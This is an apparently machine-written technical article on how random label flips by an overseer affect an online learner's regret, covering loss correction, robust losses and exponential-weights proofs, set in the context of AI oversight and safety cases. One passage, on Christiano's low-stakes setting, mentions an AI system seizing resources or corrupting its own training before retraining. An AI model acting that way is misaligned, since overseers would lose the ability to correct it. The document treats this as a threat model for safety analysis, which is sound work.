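# Why random label flips by an overseer cost an online learner only a constant factor in regret

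## What is regret, and what does it mean for an overseer's labels to be noisy?

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies learners with no separate training phase. The learner acts, incurs a loss, receives some feedback and updates before its next decision. A spam filter that adjusts whenever a user marks a message as junk works this way. An AI system whose developers keep retraining it on people's judgments of its recent output works roughly the same way. Those people, or any process that replaces them, are the overseer, and in the simplest case each judgment is a yes or a no.

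How much an overseer's mistakes matter depends on how they arise. An overseer who approves of every flattering answer trains the system to flatter. Mistakes caused by random lapses of attention, on good and bad answers alike, do much less harm, and the theory can quantify that harm as a multiplier on the learner's regret.

### The online protocol and regret

Round t of the protocol, with t running from 1 to T, has five steps.

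1. An input xₜ arrives, such as an email or a question.
2. The learner takes an action aₜ, using its current policy (a rule that maps inputs to actions).
3. The correct label yₜ fixes the true loss ℓₜ(aₜ), a number between 0 and 1. The learner never sees the correct label or the true loss directly.
4. The overseer records a label ỹₜ, which is either yₜ or its opposite.
5. The learner updates its policy in the light of ỹₜ.

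The inputs need not follow a pattern. An adversary may choose every input and every correct label to try to make the learner fail. The only randomness is in the overseer's errors in step 4 and any random choices the learner makes.

How much the learner can learn from a recorded label depends on the task. If the action is a yes-or-no answer, the label shows how either answer would have scored, so the learner has full-information feedback. If the learner writes a reply and the overseer judges only that reply, the learner has bandit feedback, meaning it learns nothing about the replies it did not write.

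Regret compares the learner's record with that of the best fixed policy in a comparison class Π:

R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − min over π in Π of Σₜ ℓₜ(π(xₜ))

The first sum is the learner's total true loss over T rounds. The second is the total true loss that the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same inputs. When any of these quantities are random, the definition uses their expected values.

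Both sums use the correct labels. Much of online learning theory instead scores predictions against the labels the learner observed. *Robust Online Classification* (2023) draws this contrast when it sets up its own problem, in which the learner observes noisy labels but is scored against the correct ones. Oversight calls for scoring against the correct labels because a system should not get credit for predicting the overseer's mistakes.

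If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps making, say, five more mistakes in every hundred rounds than the best policy. If regret grows like C√T, the average per round is C/√T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. In his textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Orabona reserves the term "no-regret" for algorithms whose average regret vanishes. For a choice among 100 fixed policies with clean labels, a bound from Resler and Mansour's *Adversarial Online Learning with noise* (2018) limits regret to about 430 after ten thousand rounds and about 4,300 after a million. The bound on total regret grows tenfold, but the bound on average regret falls from 4.3 per cent to 0.43 per cent.

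No algorithm can guarantee a better rate than this in general. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, shows that every algorithm has regret of order √T in the worst case, even when the losses come from a fixed distribution. Regret also measures performance only relative to the best policy in Π, so if that policy errs on a fifth of the inputs, a learner with vanishing average regret may err on about a fifth of them too.

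### Why regret matters for oversight

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano connected regret to oversight by focusing on a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much. People in this setting care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition rules out a system that could seize resources or corrupt its own training before anyone retrains it. It also means developers don't need to foresee every unusual input. When the inputs change, the system may do badly until it is retrained on the new cases, but the total harm is small because each decision matters little.

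Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned model (roughly, one that does what its overseers would want) at every later step. Let B be the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs, and let k be the retraining delay, the number of steps between collecting data and deploying a model trained on it. The goal is for total utility over T steps to be within O(Bk√T) of an aligned model's, where O(·) hides a constant factor. Bk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, so the goal is meaningful only if Bk is small compared with the total value at stake. If B = 1, k = 100 and the hidden constant is 1, the allowed shortfall after a million decisions is 100,000, a tenth of the most those decisions could lose. After a hundred million decisions, the fraction falls to a hundredth.

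Suppose the system outputs yₜ where an aligned model would have output y*ₜ. The shortfall at that step is Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ). Uₜ is defined with aligned behaviour from step t + 1 on, so Uₜ(yₜ), the value that remains after step t, equals Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁), the value from which step t + 1 starts. When we add the single-step shortfalls, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the sum is the total shortfall, which is the regret with the aligned model as the comparator.

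At least under full information, regret can grow more slowly with delay than the factor k in the goal allows. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) cites an optimal regret of order √((D + T) log K) for K actions, where D is the total delay over all rounds. A fixed delay of k makes D equal to kT, so regret grows with the square root of the delay, and a delay of 100 steps multiplies it by about 10.

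Ordinary regret uses a fixed comparator, but Christiano's aligned model changes during training because it has to keep up with the competence of the system being trained. According to *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025), the best possible bound for convex losses and a moving comparator is of order √(T(1 + P)), where P is the total distance the comparator moves. If the aligned model settles down, the bound is close to the one for a fixed comparator. If it moves by a constant amount every round, P is proportional to T, and the bound no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks. Christiano expected similar methods to cover a changing comparator, and was also willing to accept a comparison with the single most competent aligned model at the end of training.

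Convexity is the larger gap. A loss is convex if every line tangent to its graph over the learner's adjustable numbers stays on or below the graph, as with a bowl. The slope at the learner's current position therefore limits how much better any other position could be. Hazan's proof that gradient descent has regret of at most (3/2)GD√T relies on this limit, where G bounds the slope and D bounds the width of the set of allowed positions. A weighted choice among K fixed policies also has a convex loss, because the expected loss is linear in the weights. So the theory covers any finite set of policies, however complicated each one is, provided that the learner can keep a weight for every policy.

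Nobody can do that for all the settings of a large neural network, and the network's loss is not convex in its weights. Simple gradient methods generally cannot reach sublinear regret on arbitrary nonconvex losses without extra structure, according to Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence*. They recover the √T rate for losses that become convex after a suitable change of variables. They also give an example that violates their geometric condition, where gradient descent has regret proportional to T. Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, prove a bound for deep networks, but only for very wide ones whose weights barely move during training, so that the losses are nearly convex. The average regret falls below any chosen ε if the width grows like 1/ε⁶,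 so halving ε requires a network 64 times as wide.

Christiano granted that the √T guarantee is proved only for convex losses, but gave a heuristic reason to expect something like it for other losses. He argued that when gradient descent fails to find the best weights, the failure hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, and that any satisfactory alignment scheme must in any case explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find. This is a fair reason to hope for √T behaviour but not a proof, and the same limitation applies to everything below that uses a regret theorem.

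Christiano assumed a perfect objective, but the argument only needs the training loss to be an unbiased estimate of expected utility, meaning one that is right on average. Hazan's convex theory shows why this can be enough. Suppose gradient descent receives, in place of each true gradient, a random vector whose average is the true gradient and whose mean squared length is at most G². The expected gap to the optimum still shrinks like 1/√T. Errors that average to zero increase G but don't change the rate.

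The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) relies on this kind of reasoning in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular deployment is safe. The sketch concerns a hypothetical AI research agent in an offline datacentre, which its developers reset after each run. Two copies of the model debate, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. The sketch adopts Christiano's low-stakes goal and calls for continued training throughout deployment. UK AISI writes that the judge's "random errors should wash out over the course of training", which leaves systematic error as the worry. But random errors in yes-or-no judgments do not cancel out by themselves.

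### What a random flip does to a label

The standard model of random labelling error comes from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which uses the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During the learning phase, someone searches every traveller thoroughly, and the result of the search is the label. Occasionally a search misses contraband, or finds some that somebody else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. In the model, each search gives the wrong label with the same probability, independently of the others. Later researchers call this random classification noise.

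The flip rate, ρ, is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the correct one. Angluin and Laird required it to be below one half. At exactly one half the recorded labels carry no information, and above one half they describe the reverse of the correct rule. Angluin and Laird also report a result of Kearns and Li on deliberate error. If an adversary controls the faulty examples, then for a wide range of problems no learner can reduce its error to the rate of faulty examples or below. A learner aiming for 5 per cent error on such a problem could therefore tolerate fewer than 5 per cent malicious examples, whereas it could tolerate any rate of independent flips below 50 per cent, given enough data.

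Noise is symmetric when the flip rate is the same for both correct labels. Often the rates will differ. A tired reviewer, for example, may miss real faults far more often than they invent false ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues study class-conditional noise, where the flip rate depends only on the correct label. The label flips with probability ρ+ when the correct label is positive and ρ− when it is negative, and the two rates must add up to less than one. The signal factor, also called Youden's index, is J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, which equals 1 − 2ρ under symmetric noise. In both models the noise is fresh, meaning that each judgment has a new, independent chance of a flip. Noise is frozen when the flips happen once and then stay in a dataset that developers reuse.

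When an overseer flips yes-or-no labels, the errors do not cancel, because their direction depends on the correct label. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, a wrong record can only be too low when the correct label is 1 and too high when it is 0. Numerical scores can instead have errors that average zero whatever the correct score is. If an essay deserves 6.0 and the marker reports 6.0 plus an error of this kind, the average of many such reports approaches 6.0 without any correction. Some work on noisy feedback assumes this kind of error, and Resler and Mansour cite examples with zero-mean Gaussian noise.

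If a share p of the correct labels are yes, the expected share of yes among the recorded labels is ρ− + Jp.

| Correct share of yes | Score with zero-mean error | Symmetric flips, ρ = 20% | Class-conditional flips, ρ+ = 30%, ρ− = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 64% |

Symmetric flips pull the average toward the middle. Both sets of flips in the table have J = 0.6, so both reduce the gap between the top and bottom rows from 80 points to 48, but the unequal rates also shift the average downward. This shift can change which label is in the majority. With ρ+ = 30% and ρ− = 10%, a type of answer whose correct label is yes 60 per cent of the time is labelled yes only 46 per cent of the time, and a learner that copies the majority of recorded labels will reject it. At these rates, the correct label must be yes more than two thirds of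 the time before most of the recorded labels are yes. Natarajan and colleagues give the general formula for this threshold.

Differences between policies' error rates shrink by the same factor. In the symmetric case, as Angluin and Laird calculate, a policy whose true error rate is d disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)d. If the flip rate ρ is 20 per cent, two policies that truly err 5 and 15 per cent of the time appear to err 23 and 29 per cent of the time. The better policy still looks better, but by six points instead of ten, so the learner needs more rounds to tell the two apart.

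A flip becomes a zero-mean error only after the label is rescaled. Subtracting ρ− from the recorded label and dividing by J gives a number whose average is the correct label, and a corrected loss applies the same idea to the learner's loss. Because J is smaller than one, dividing by it also magnifies the random scatter, which raises the learner's regret. The main result is that if an overseer's judgments flip independently at one common rate ρ below one half, a learner can keep its regret against the true loss to about 1/(1 − 2ρ) times what clean labels would allow. Resler and Mansour prove this for a choice among K actions, with regret of order √(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ) under full information. The multiplier is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 2 at 25 per cent and 10 at 45 per cent.

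## How can a flipped label give an unbiased estimate of the true loss?

A rescaled label equals the correct label on average, but a learner trains on losses. A binary classifier usually outputs a score s, whose sign gives its answer and whose size gives its confidence. Its mistake count jumps between 0 and 1 when s changes sign, so the count is hard to minimise directly. Developers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−ys)), where the label y is +1 for yes and −1 for no. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct such a loss for class-conditional noise when the learner knows the two flip rates.

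### Two equations, one for each correct label

Suppose the learner fixes its score s before the overseer judges the item. Let ℓ(s, +) be the loss if the correct label is yes, and ℓ(s, −) the loss if it is no. The learner can compute both losses but doesn't know which applies. The corrected loss ℓ̃ also has two values, ℓ̃(s, +) for a recorded yes and ℓ̃(s, −) for a recorded no. Its average over the flips should equal the true loss, whichever label is correct.

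If the correct label is yes, the overseer records yes with probability 1 − ρ+ and no with probability ρ+, so we need

(1 − ρ+) ℓ̃(s, +) + ρ+ ℓ̃(s, −) = ℓ(s, +)

If the correct label is no, we need

ρ− ℓ̃(s, +) + (1 − ρ−) ℓ̃(s, −) = ℓ(s, −)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ρ− and the second by ρ+, then subtract. The terms in ℓ̃(s, −) cancel, and ℓ̃(s, +) is left with the coefficient (1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) − ρ+ρ−, which simplifies to 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. This is the signal factor J. The same steps give the other value:

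ℓ̃(s, +) = [(1 − ρ−) ℓ(s, +) − ρ+ ℓ(s, −)] / J

ℓ̃(s, −) = [(1 − ρ+) ℓ(s, −) − ρ− ℓ(s, +)] / J

If ρy is the flip rate when the correct label is y, one formula covers both cases: ℓ̃(s, y) = [(1 − ρ₋y) ℓ(s, y) − ρy ℓ(s, −y)] / J.

Suppose yes and no labels are each flipped 20 per cent of the time, so J = 0.6, and a score has a loss of 0.2 if the correct label is yes and 1.8 if it is no. After a recorded yes, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.8)/0.6 = −0.33. After a recorded no, it is (0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 0.2)/0.6 = 2.33. If the correct label is yes, the average is 0.8 × (−0.33) + 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.2, which is the true loss. If the correct label is no, the weights swap and the average is 1.8, again the true loss. Without the correction, the two averages would be 0.52 and 1.48.

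The estimate stays unbiased even when an adversary chooses the inputs and the share of correct labels that are yes, as in the online protocol, because the formula depends on neither. The two equations hold at every score, so they also hold for slopes. Applying the formula to the slopes of the loss therefore gives a random slope whose average is the true slope, which is enough for gradient descent.

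The learner must choose its score before seeing the recorded label. Otherwise the score would depend on the flip, and the corrected loss would no longer average to the true loss. An online learner meets this condition automatically because it answers before hearing the judgment. For a learner that trains repeatedly on one fixed set of labels, which doesn't meet the condition, Natarajan and colleagues bound the gap between the average corrected loss and the true expected loss simultaneously for all the rules the learner might choose. Their bound loosens as the set of rules grows richer.

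### What the correction costs

When the loss counts mistakes and the flip rate is 20 per cent, the correction changes a loss of 0 to −1/3 and a loss of 1 to 4/3. An answer that agrees with the recorded label gets a negative loss because this must offset, on average, the penalties that correct answers receive when the label is flipped.

For any loss and any score, the difference between the two corrected values is 1/J times the difference between the two original values. With a fixed correct label and symmetric flips, the variance of the corrected loss is therefore ρ(1 − ρ)(ℓ(s, +) − ℓ(s, −))²/J². For a mistake count, the squared difference is 1, which gives the figures below. The last column is the number of labels needed to reduce the standard error of a measured error rate to one percentage point, counting only the uncertainty that the flips add.

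| Flip rate | Corrected loss, answer agrees with record | Corrected loss, answer disagrees | Standard deviation from flips | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.13 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 1,400 |
| 20% | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4,400 |
| 30% | −0.75 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 13,000 |
| 40% | −2 | 3 | 2.45 | 60,000 |

Unequal flip rates increase the slope and range of the corrected loss slightly more than equal rates with the same J. If the original loss has a slope of at most L, the corrected loss has a slope of at most (1 + |ρ+ − ρ−|)L/J, because the sizes of the two coefficients in the formula add up to 1 + ρ+ − ρ− for a recorded yes and 1 + ρ− − ρ+ for a recorded no. The range of a loss between 0 and 1 widens by the same factor. Flip rates of 30 and 10 per cent multiply the range and slope by 2, while two rates of 20 per cent, which give the same J, multiply them by 1.67. The regret of gradient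 descent grows in proportion to the largest slope it encounters.

### Does the corrected loss stay convex?

The correction subtracts a multiple of one convex function from another, so the result may not be convex. Natarajan and colleagues show that it is convex if the loss has the same curvature for both labels at every score. The curvature of the corrected loss is then (1 − ρ− − ρ+)/J = 1 times the original curvature. The squared loss, the logistic loss and the Huber loss (quadratic for moderate scores and linear beyond them) all meet this condition.

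The logistic loss, for example, has values for the two labels that differ by exactly the score s, so the corrected loss after a recorded yes is the ordinary logistic loss minus (ρ+/J)s. At a flip rate of 20 per cent, the correction tilts the curve by a third of a unit per unit of score and does not change its curvature. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, identify a family of losses with this property. In each, the label enters only through a term that is linear in the score, so label noise affects only that term.

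The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), which a standard kind of classifier called a support vector machine minimises, fails the condition. The loss bends at s = 1 for a yes and at s = −1 for a no. With 20 per cent flips, the corrected version for a recorded yes has a slope of −1.33 below s = −1, −1.67 between −1 and 1, and −0.33 above 1. A convex function's slope never falls from left to right, but this slope falls at s = −1.

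The non-convexity of the corrected hinge loss doesn't harm an online learner, which takes one step per judgment and needs a slope that is right only on average. The corrected loss averages to the ordinary hinge loss, which is convex, and the regret proof doesn't need the individual corrected losses to be convex. A batch learner is worse off because it has to minimise the sum of corrected losses over a fixed dataset, and that sum can be non-convex. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) calls this contrast striking and notes that with enough data the sum lies within some small ε of a convex function, and that minimising the largest convex function below the sum comes within 2ε of the best value. But computing that function is hard in general.

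The tilt also removes the lower limit on the corrected logistic loss, a problem the convexity condition doesn't address. For a single recorded yes, the corrected loss keeps falling as the score rises. Averaged over flips, it is still the ordinary logistic loss, which never goes below zero. But a model flexible enough to give every training example its own score can push its total corrected loss towards minus infinity by continually raising the scores of examples recorded as yes and lowering those of examples recorded as no, including the ones with flipped labels.

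### More than two labels: backward and forward correction

With many classes, the flip rates form a noise matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the overseer records class j when the correct class is i. The vector of corrected losses is the inverse of M times the vector of losses for the possible labels. With two classes, M holds the coefficients of the two equations above, and its determinant is J. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this backward correction, because it goes one step back through the noise.

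van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, give a method of this kind for any known corruption that some transformation can undo. An earlier paper, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), lists semi-supervised learning and partial labels (sets of candidates that include the correct one) among the cases. It measures the price of a corruption by the ratio of the largest corrected loss to the largest original loss. For a mistake count, this ratio is 4/3 at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 3 at 40 per cent.

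A learner can tolerate more symmetric noise when there are more classes. With K classes and flipped labels spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones, the signal factor is 1 − ρK/(K − 1). For ten classes and a flip rate of 80 per cent, the correct class still gets 20 per cent of the labels, while each wrong class gets about 9 per cent. The signal factor is then 1/9, so the correction multiplies the differences between losses by nine. The signal factor reaches zero at a flip rate of 90 per cent for ten classes, compared with 50 per cent for two.

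Forward correction keeps the loss function unchanged and adjusts the model's predictions to account for the noise. Suppose a model gives an answer a 90 per cent chance of being correct and the flip rate is 20 per cent. The predicted probability that the overseer records yes is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Training compares this probability with the recorded label. With the usual logarithmic loss, the model's loss is 0.30 for a recorded yes and 1.35 for a recorded no. Backward correction would give −0.63 and 3.03.

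Patrini and colleagues prove that the same predictions minimize the forward loss on noisy data and the original loss on clean data. This holds for losses such as cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss for several classes), provided the network is expressive enough to make those predictions. This property is weaker than being an unbiased estimate of the true loss, which the forward loss is not. A regret bound against the true loss needs the backward loss, because the bound sums losses over rounds and each estimate must equal the true loss on average.

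Forward correction usually did better in training deep networks, though. Patrini and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes, and gave the learner the true noise matrix. In the last row for each dataset, they gave each label in certain classes a 60 per cent chance of changing to one similar class, such as from cat to dog. Each figure is the test accuracy from a single run.

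| Dataset and noise | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 90.1% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.6% | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% to a similar class | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 57.9% | 55.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% to a similar class | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% |

At a flip rate of 60 per cent, most of the recorded labels in the affected classes are wrong, but forward correction still recovers nearly all the accuracy because it uses a matrix that specifies which classes the labels were flipped to. Backward correction also helps substantially at that rate, but under mild symmetric noise it does worse than no correction. Patrini and colleagues doubt that the reason is statistical, since both methods find the best predictions given unlimited data. They suspect numerical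 problems in inverting the matrix, or a loss whose coefficients differ so widely that training becomes harder. Another plausible cause is that the corrected loss has no lower limit.

### Losses that need no correction

Some losses let the learner skip the correction, and even the flip rate, when the noise is symmetric. Suppose that the losses for the two labels always add up to a constant C, whatever the score. Replacing ℓ(s, −y) with C − ℓ(s, y) in the formula gives

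ℓ̃(s, y) = [ℓ(s, y) − ρC] / (1 − 2ρ)

The corrected loss is then the original loss, scaled and shifted by amounts that don't depend on the score, so whatever minimises one also minimises the other. Ghosh and colleagues proved that such losses tolerate symmetric noise. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lists three of them: the mistake count, the ramp loss (a hinge loss with a ceiling) and the unhinged loss.

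*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) introduced the unhinged loss, which is 1 − s for a yes and 1 + s for a no. This is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. The two losses sum to 2 at every score. At the worked example's score of 0.8, they are 0.2 and 1.8. Up to scaling and shifting, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss with a constant sum. If the sum is a constant C, the loss for a no is C − ℓ(s, +). For both this and ℓ(s, +) to be convex, ℓ(s, +) can't curve up or down, so it must be a straight line.

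If the size of its weights is limited, a linear classifier that minimises the unhinged loss has weights that point along the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Symmetric flips multiply that average by 1 − 2ρ without changing its direction, so the classifier's answers stay the same. Van Rooyen and colleagues also show that, when scores are bounded, a classifier's excess unhinged loss on clean data is exactly 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess on noisy data.

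A classifier can be immune to noise and still be inaccurate. Suppose every correct label is yes, 40 per cent of the inputs sit at the point (1, 10) and the rest sit at (1, −5). A rule that uses only the first coordinate classifies every input correctly. But the average input is (1, 1), which gives (1, −5) a score of −4, so the unhinged classifier gets 60 per cent of the inputs wrong with or without noise. On one of the benchmark datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues used, the unhinged loss gave an error rate of 19 per cent with clean labels, compared with 5 per cent for the hinge loss.

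The squared loss can also be robust, even though its values on the two labels don't sum to a constant. Manwani and Sastry showed in 2013 that for linear classifiers, symmetric noise only rescales the weights that minimize it. These results depend on equal flip rates. If the rates differ, the noise scales the loss by 1 − 2ρ+ on items whose correct label is yes and by 1 − 2ρ− on the others, which can move the minimum.

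### Random flips can defeat an uncorrected convex loss

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote among many crude rules. Algorithms such as AdaBoost choose the weights by minimising a convex potential, which is a smooth convex function of ys that never rises and approaches zero as ys grows. The logistic loss is one example. Long and Servedio proved a theorem in 2010 that *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates as follows. For any convex potential and any flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a problem that some linear rule solves perfectly, but on which minimising the potential over linear rules with noisy labels does no better than random guessing.

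Their example, as van Rooyen and colleagues present it, has three points, and the correct label for each is yes. A quarter of the inputs are at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, 5γ) and half at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. A positive weight on the first coordinate and none on the second classifies all three correctly. With γ = 0.05, symmetric flips at 20 per cent and the logistic loss, setting the slopes of the expected loss to zero gives weights of about 1.6 and 2.6. The third point's score is then 0.05 × (1.6 − 2.6) = −0.05, so the classifier gets half of the inputs wrong, however much data it has.

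A large first weight would give all three points positive scores, but it would also produce a very large loss on each flipped label at the first point, (1, 0), so the weight stays small. The second weight then grows to fit the second point, which worsens the fit to the third. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports the same pattern in a larger version of the problem, where mislabelled examples far from the boundary strongly influenced the boosting algorithm, while each example it misclassified had little influence.

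Van Rooyen and colleagues trained classifiers on 800 noisy examples from the three-point problem with γ = 0.5. With the hinge loss, the average error was 15 per cent at a flip rate of 10 per cent and 42 per cent at a flip rate of 40 per cent. With the unhinged loss, it was zero at both rates.

The theorem doesn't apply to the corrected logistic loss, which isn't a convex potential because its tilt takes it below zero at high scores. Its average over the flips is the clean logistic loss, and minimizing that classifies the three points correctly. A strong penalty on the squared size of the weights also avoids the failure, because it keeps all scores near zero, where any convex potential is nearly a straight line and so behaves like the unhinged loss. A learner with a rich enough set of rules avoids it too, given enough data, because symmetric flips never change which label is more likely at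 a given input. Later papers often omit these conditions. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects their descriptions of the result, and several present it as a failure of convex potentials in general, without mentioning linear rules.

### How the corrections have performed

In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues tested the corrected logistic loss on six small public datasets. They flipped labels in the training data, tuned the assumed flip rates on the noisy data and measured accuracy against clean labels. The third column below, calculated from the class sizes, shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

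| Dataset | Examples | Commoner answer | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 263 | 70.7% | 70.1% | 67.8% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 65.1% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Thyroid | 215 | 69.8% | 87.8% | 83.1% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 70.0% | 71.8% | 67.2% |
| Heart | 270 | 55.6% | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Image | 2,086 | 57.0% | 82.5% | 63.5% |

At 20 per cent flips, the method clearly learned something on four of the six datasets. At 40 per cent, it beat a constant answer by more than two percentage points only on the thyroid and image datasets. The theory predicts this difficulty, because at that flip rate it takes about 60,000 labels to measure a single classifier's error rate to within one percentage point, and these datasets have between 215 and 2,086 examples. On an artificial two-dimensional problem with a clean linear boundary, the same method reached 98.5 per cent accuracy with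 40 per cent of the labels flipped.

Recent work on deep networks mostly looks for losses that work without knowing the flip rates. With several classes, the constant-sum condition requires the losses over all possible labels to add up to a constant. Hu and Ma (2026) note in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* that such losses are hard to optimise. Mean absolute error, for example, has almost no slope when the model gives the recorded label a probability near zero, so the model learns very slowly from the examples it gets most wrong. In their tests on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, a version of cross-entropy rescaled to have a constant sum reached 29 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for ordinary cross-entropy.

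Hu and Ma combine two components. The first compares the recorded class with each other class in turn. The second subtracts a fraction of the losses on the other labels from the loss on the recorded label. When that fraction is ρ/(K − 1 − ρ), the second component equals backward correction for symmetric noise, up to an overall scale. Hu and Ma choose the fraction without estimating ρ, and mostly keep their settings the same across noise levels.

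On CIFAR-10, one of their two losses reached 90 per cent accuracy with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, 87 per cent with 40 per cent flipped and 65 per cent with 80 per cent flipped. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 75, 58 and 19 per cent. On the noisiest available set of labels with real human mistakes, their loss reached 82 per cent and cross-entropy reached 62 per cent.

Much of the gap comes from training on the same labels many times. Hu and Ma describe how correctly labelled examples dominate early training and move the network's predictions on mislabelled examples toward the right class, after which the network starts to memorise the wrong labels. The label flips in these benchmarks stay the same throughout training, so the network's predictions come to depend on the flips that the correction has to average over.

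## Why does regret grow only by one over one minus twice the flip rate?

In any single round, the corrected loss equals the true loss on average. A regret bound has to cover all T rounds, during which the learner keeps changing its policy in response to labels that may be wrong. For two standard algorithms, exponential weights and gradient descent, the usual proof for clean labels still works, and the bound rises only because the corrected loss is more spread out than the true loss.

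### Choosing among K policies

Suppose the comparison class contains K policies, each of which answers yes or no. In round t, policy i has a true loss ℓₜ(i) of 0 if its answer matches the correct label and 1 if it doesn't. The learner sees only the observed loss cₜ(i), which compares the answer with the recorded label. Under symmetric noise, cₜ(i) is the opposite of ℓₜ(i) with probability ρ. For a mistake count, the corrected loss simplifies to

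ℓ̃ₜ(i) = (cₜ(i) − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

Resler and Mansour feed this unbiased estimate into exponential weights, which works as follows.

1. Every policy starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the learner picks a policy at random and gives its answer. The probability of picking policy i is qₜ(i), its share of the total weight.
3. When the recorded label arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of each policy by exp(−ηℓ̃ₜ(i)).

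The step size η sets how strongly one label moves the weights. The proof follows the total weight Wₜ and bounds it from both sides. After one round,

Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ = Σᵢ qₜ(i) exp(−ηℓ̃ₜ(i)) ≤ 1 − η Σᵢ qₜ(i) ℓ̃ₜ(i) + η² Σᵢ qₜ(i) ℓ̃ₜ(i)²

because eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x² whenever x ≤ 1. Taking logarithms, using ln(1 + z) ≤ z and adding up the rounds gives an upper bound on ln(W_T₊₁/W₁). For the lower bound, note that the total weight is at least the weight of any one policy k, which ends at exp(−η Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(k)), and that W₁ = K. Putting the two bounds together and dividing by η gives

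Σₜ Σᵢ qₜ(i) ℓ̃ₜ(i) − Σₜ ℓ̃ₜ(k) ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ Σᵢ qₜ(i) ℓ̃ₜ(i)²

Nothing random has entered yet, so this inequality holds for every possible sequence of flips. The next step is to average over the flips. The probabilities qₜ(i) depend only on earlier labels, so each corrected loss on the left averages to the true loss, and the left side becomes the regret against policy k. On the right, the average of ℓ̃ₜ(i)² is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ)², because cₜ(i) − ρ is never larger than 1 in size. Therefore

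R(T) ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/(1 − 2ρ)²

With η = (1 − 2ρ)√(ln K / T), each term equals √(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ), and the bound is

R(T) ≤ 2√(T ln K) / (1 − 2ρ)

The exponent condition x ≤ 1 holds if T is at least (ln K)/4, which for 100 policies means at least two rounds. When the overseer flips a label, the observed losses of all K policies reverse together, but the proof still holds because it uses only the average and the average square of each policy's loss.

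The flips multiply the second term by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², but the final bound contains only the first power because the learner can take smaller steps. Smaller steps reduce the damage from scatter but slow down learning. With the step size that best balances these two effects, the regret bound grows like the square root of the scatter. A learner that corrected its losses but kept the clean-label step size √(ln K / T) would have a bound of √(T ln K) × (1 + 1/(1 − 2ρ)²). For 100 policies and 10,000 rounds, that is 811 at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 5,580 at 40 per cent. The tuned step size gives lower bounds at both flip rates.

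| Flip rate | Gap between the two corrected losses | Tuned step size | Regret bound | Bound per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.0215 | 429 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 0.0129 | 715 | 7.2 |
| 40% | 5 | 0.0043 | 2,146 | 21.5 |

### A shorter proof, and why the learner need not know the flip rate

Under symmetric noise there is a quicker route to the same bound. The flips multiply any difference in error rates by 1 − 2ρ, so in expectation

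observed regret against policy k = (1 − 2ρ) × true regret against policy k

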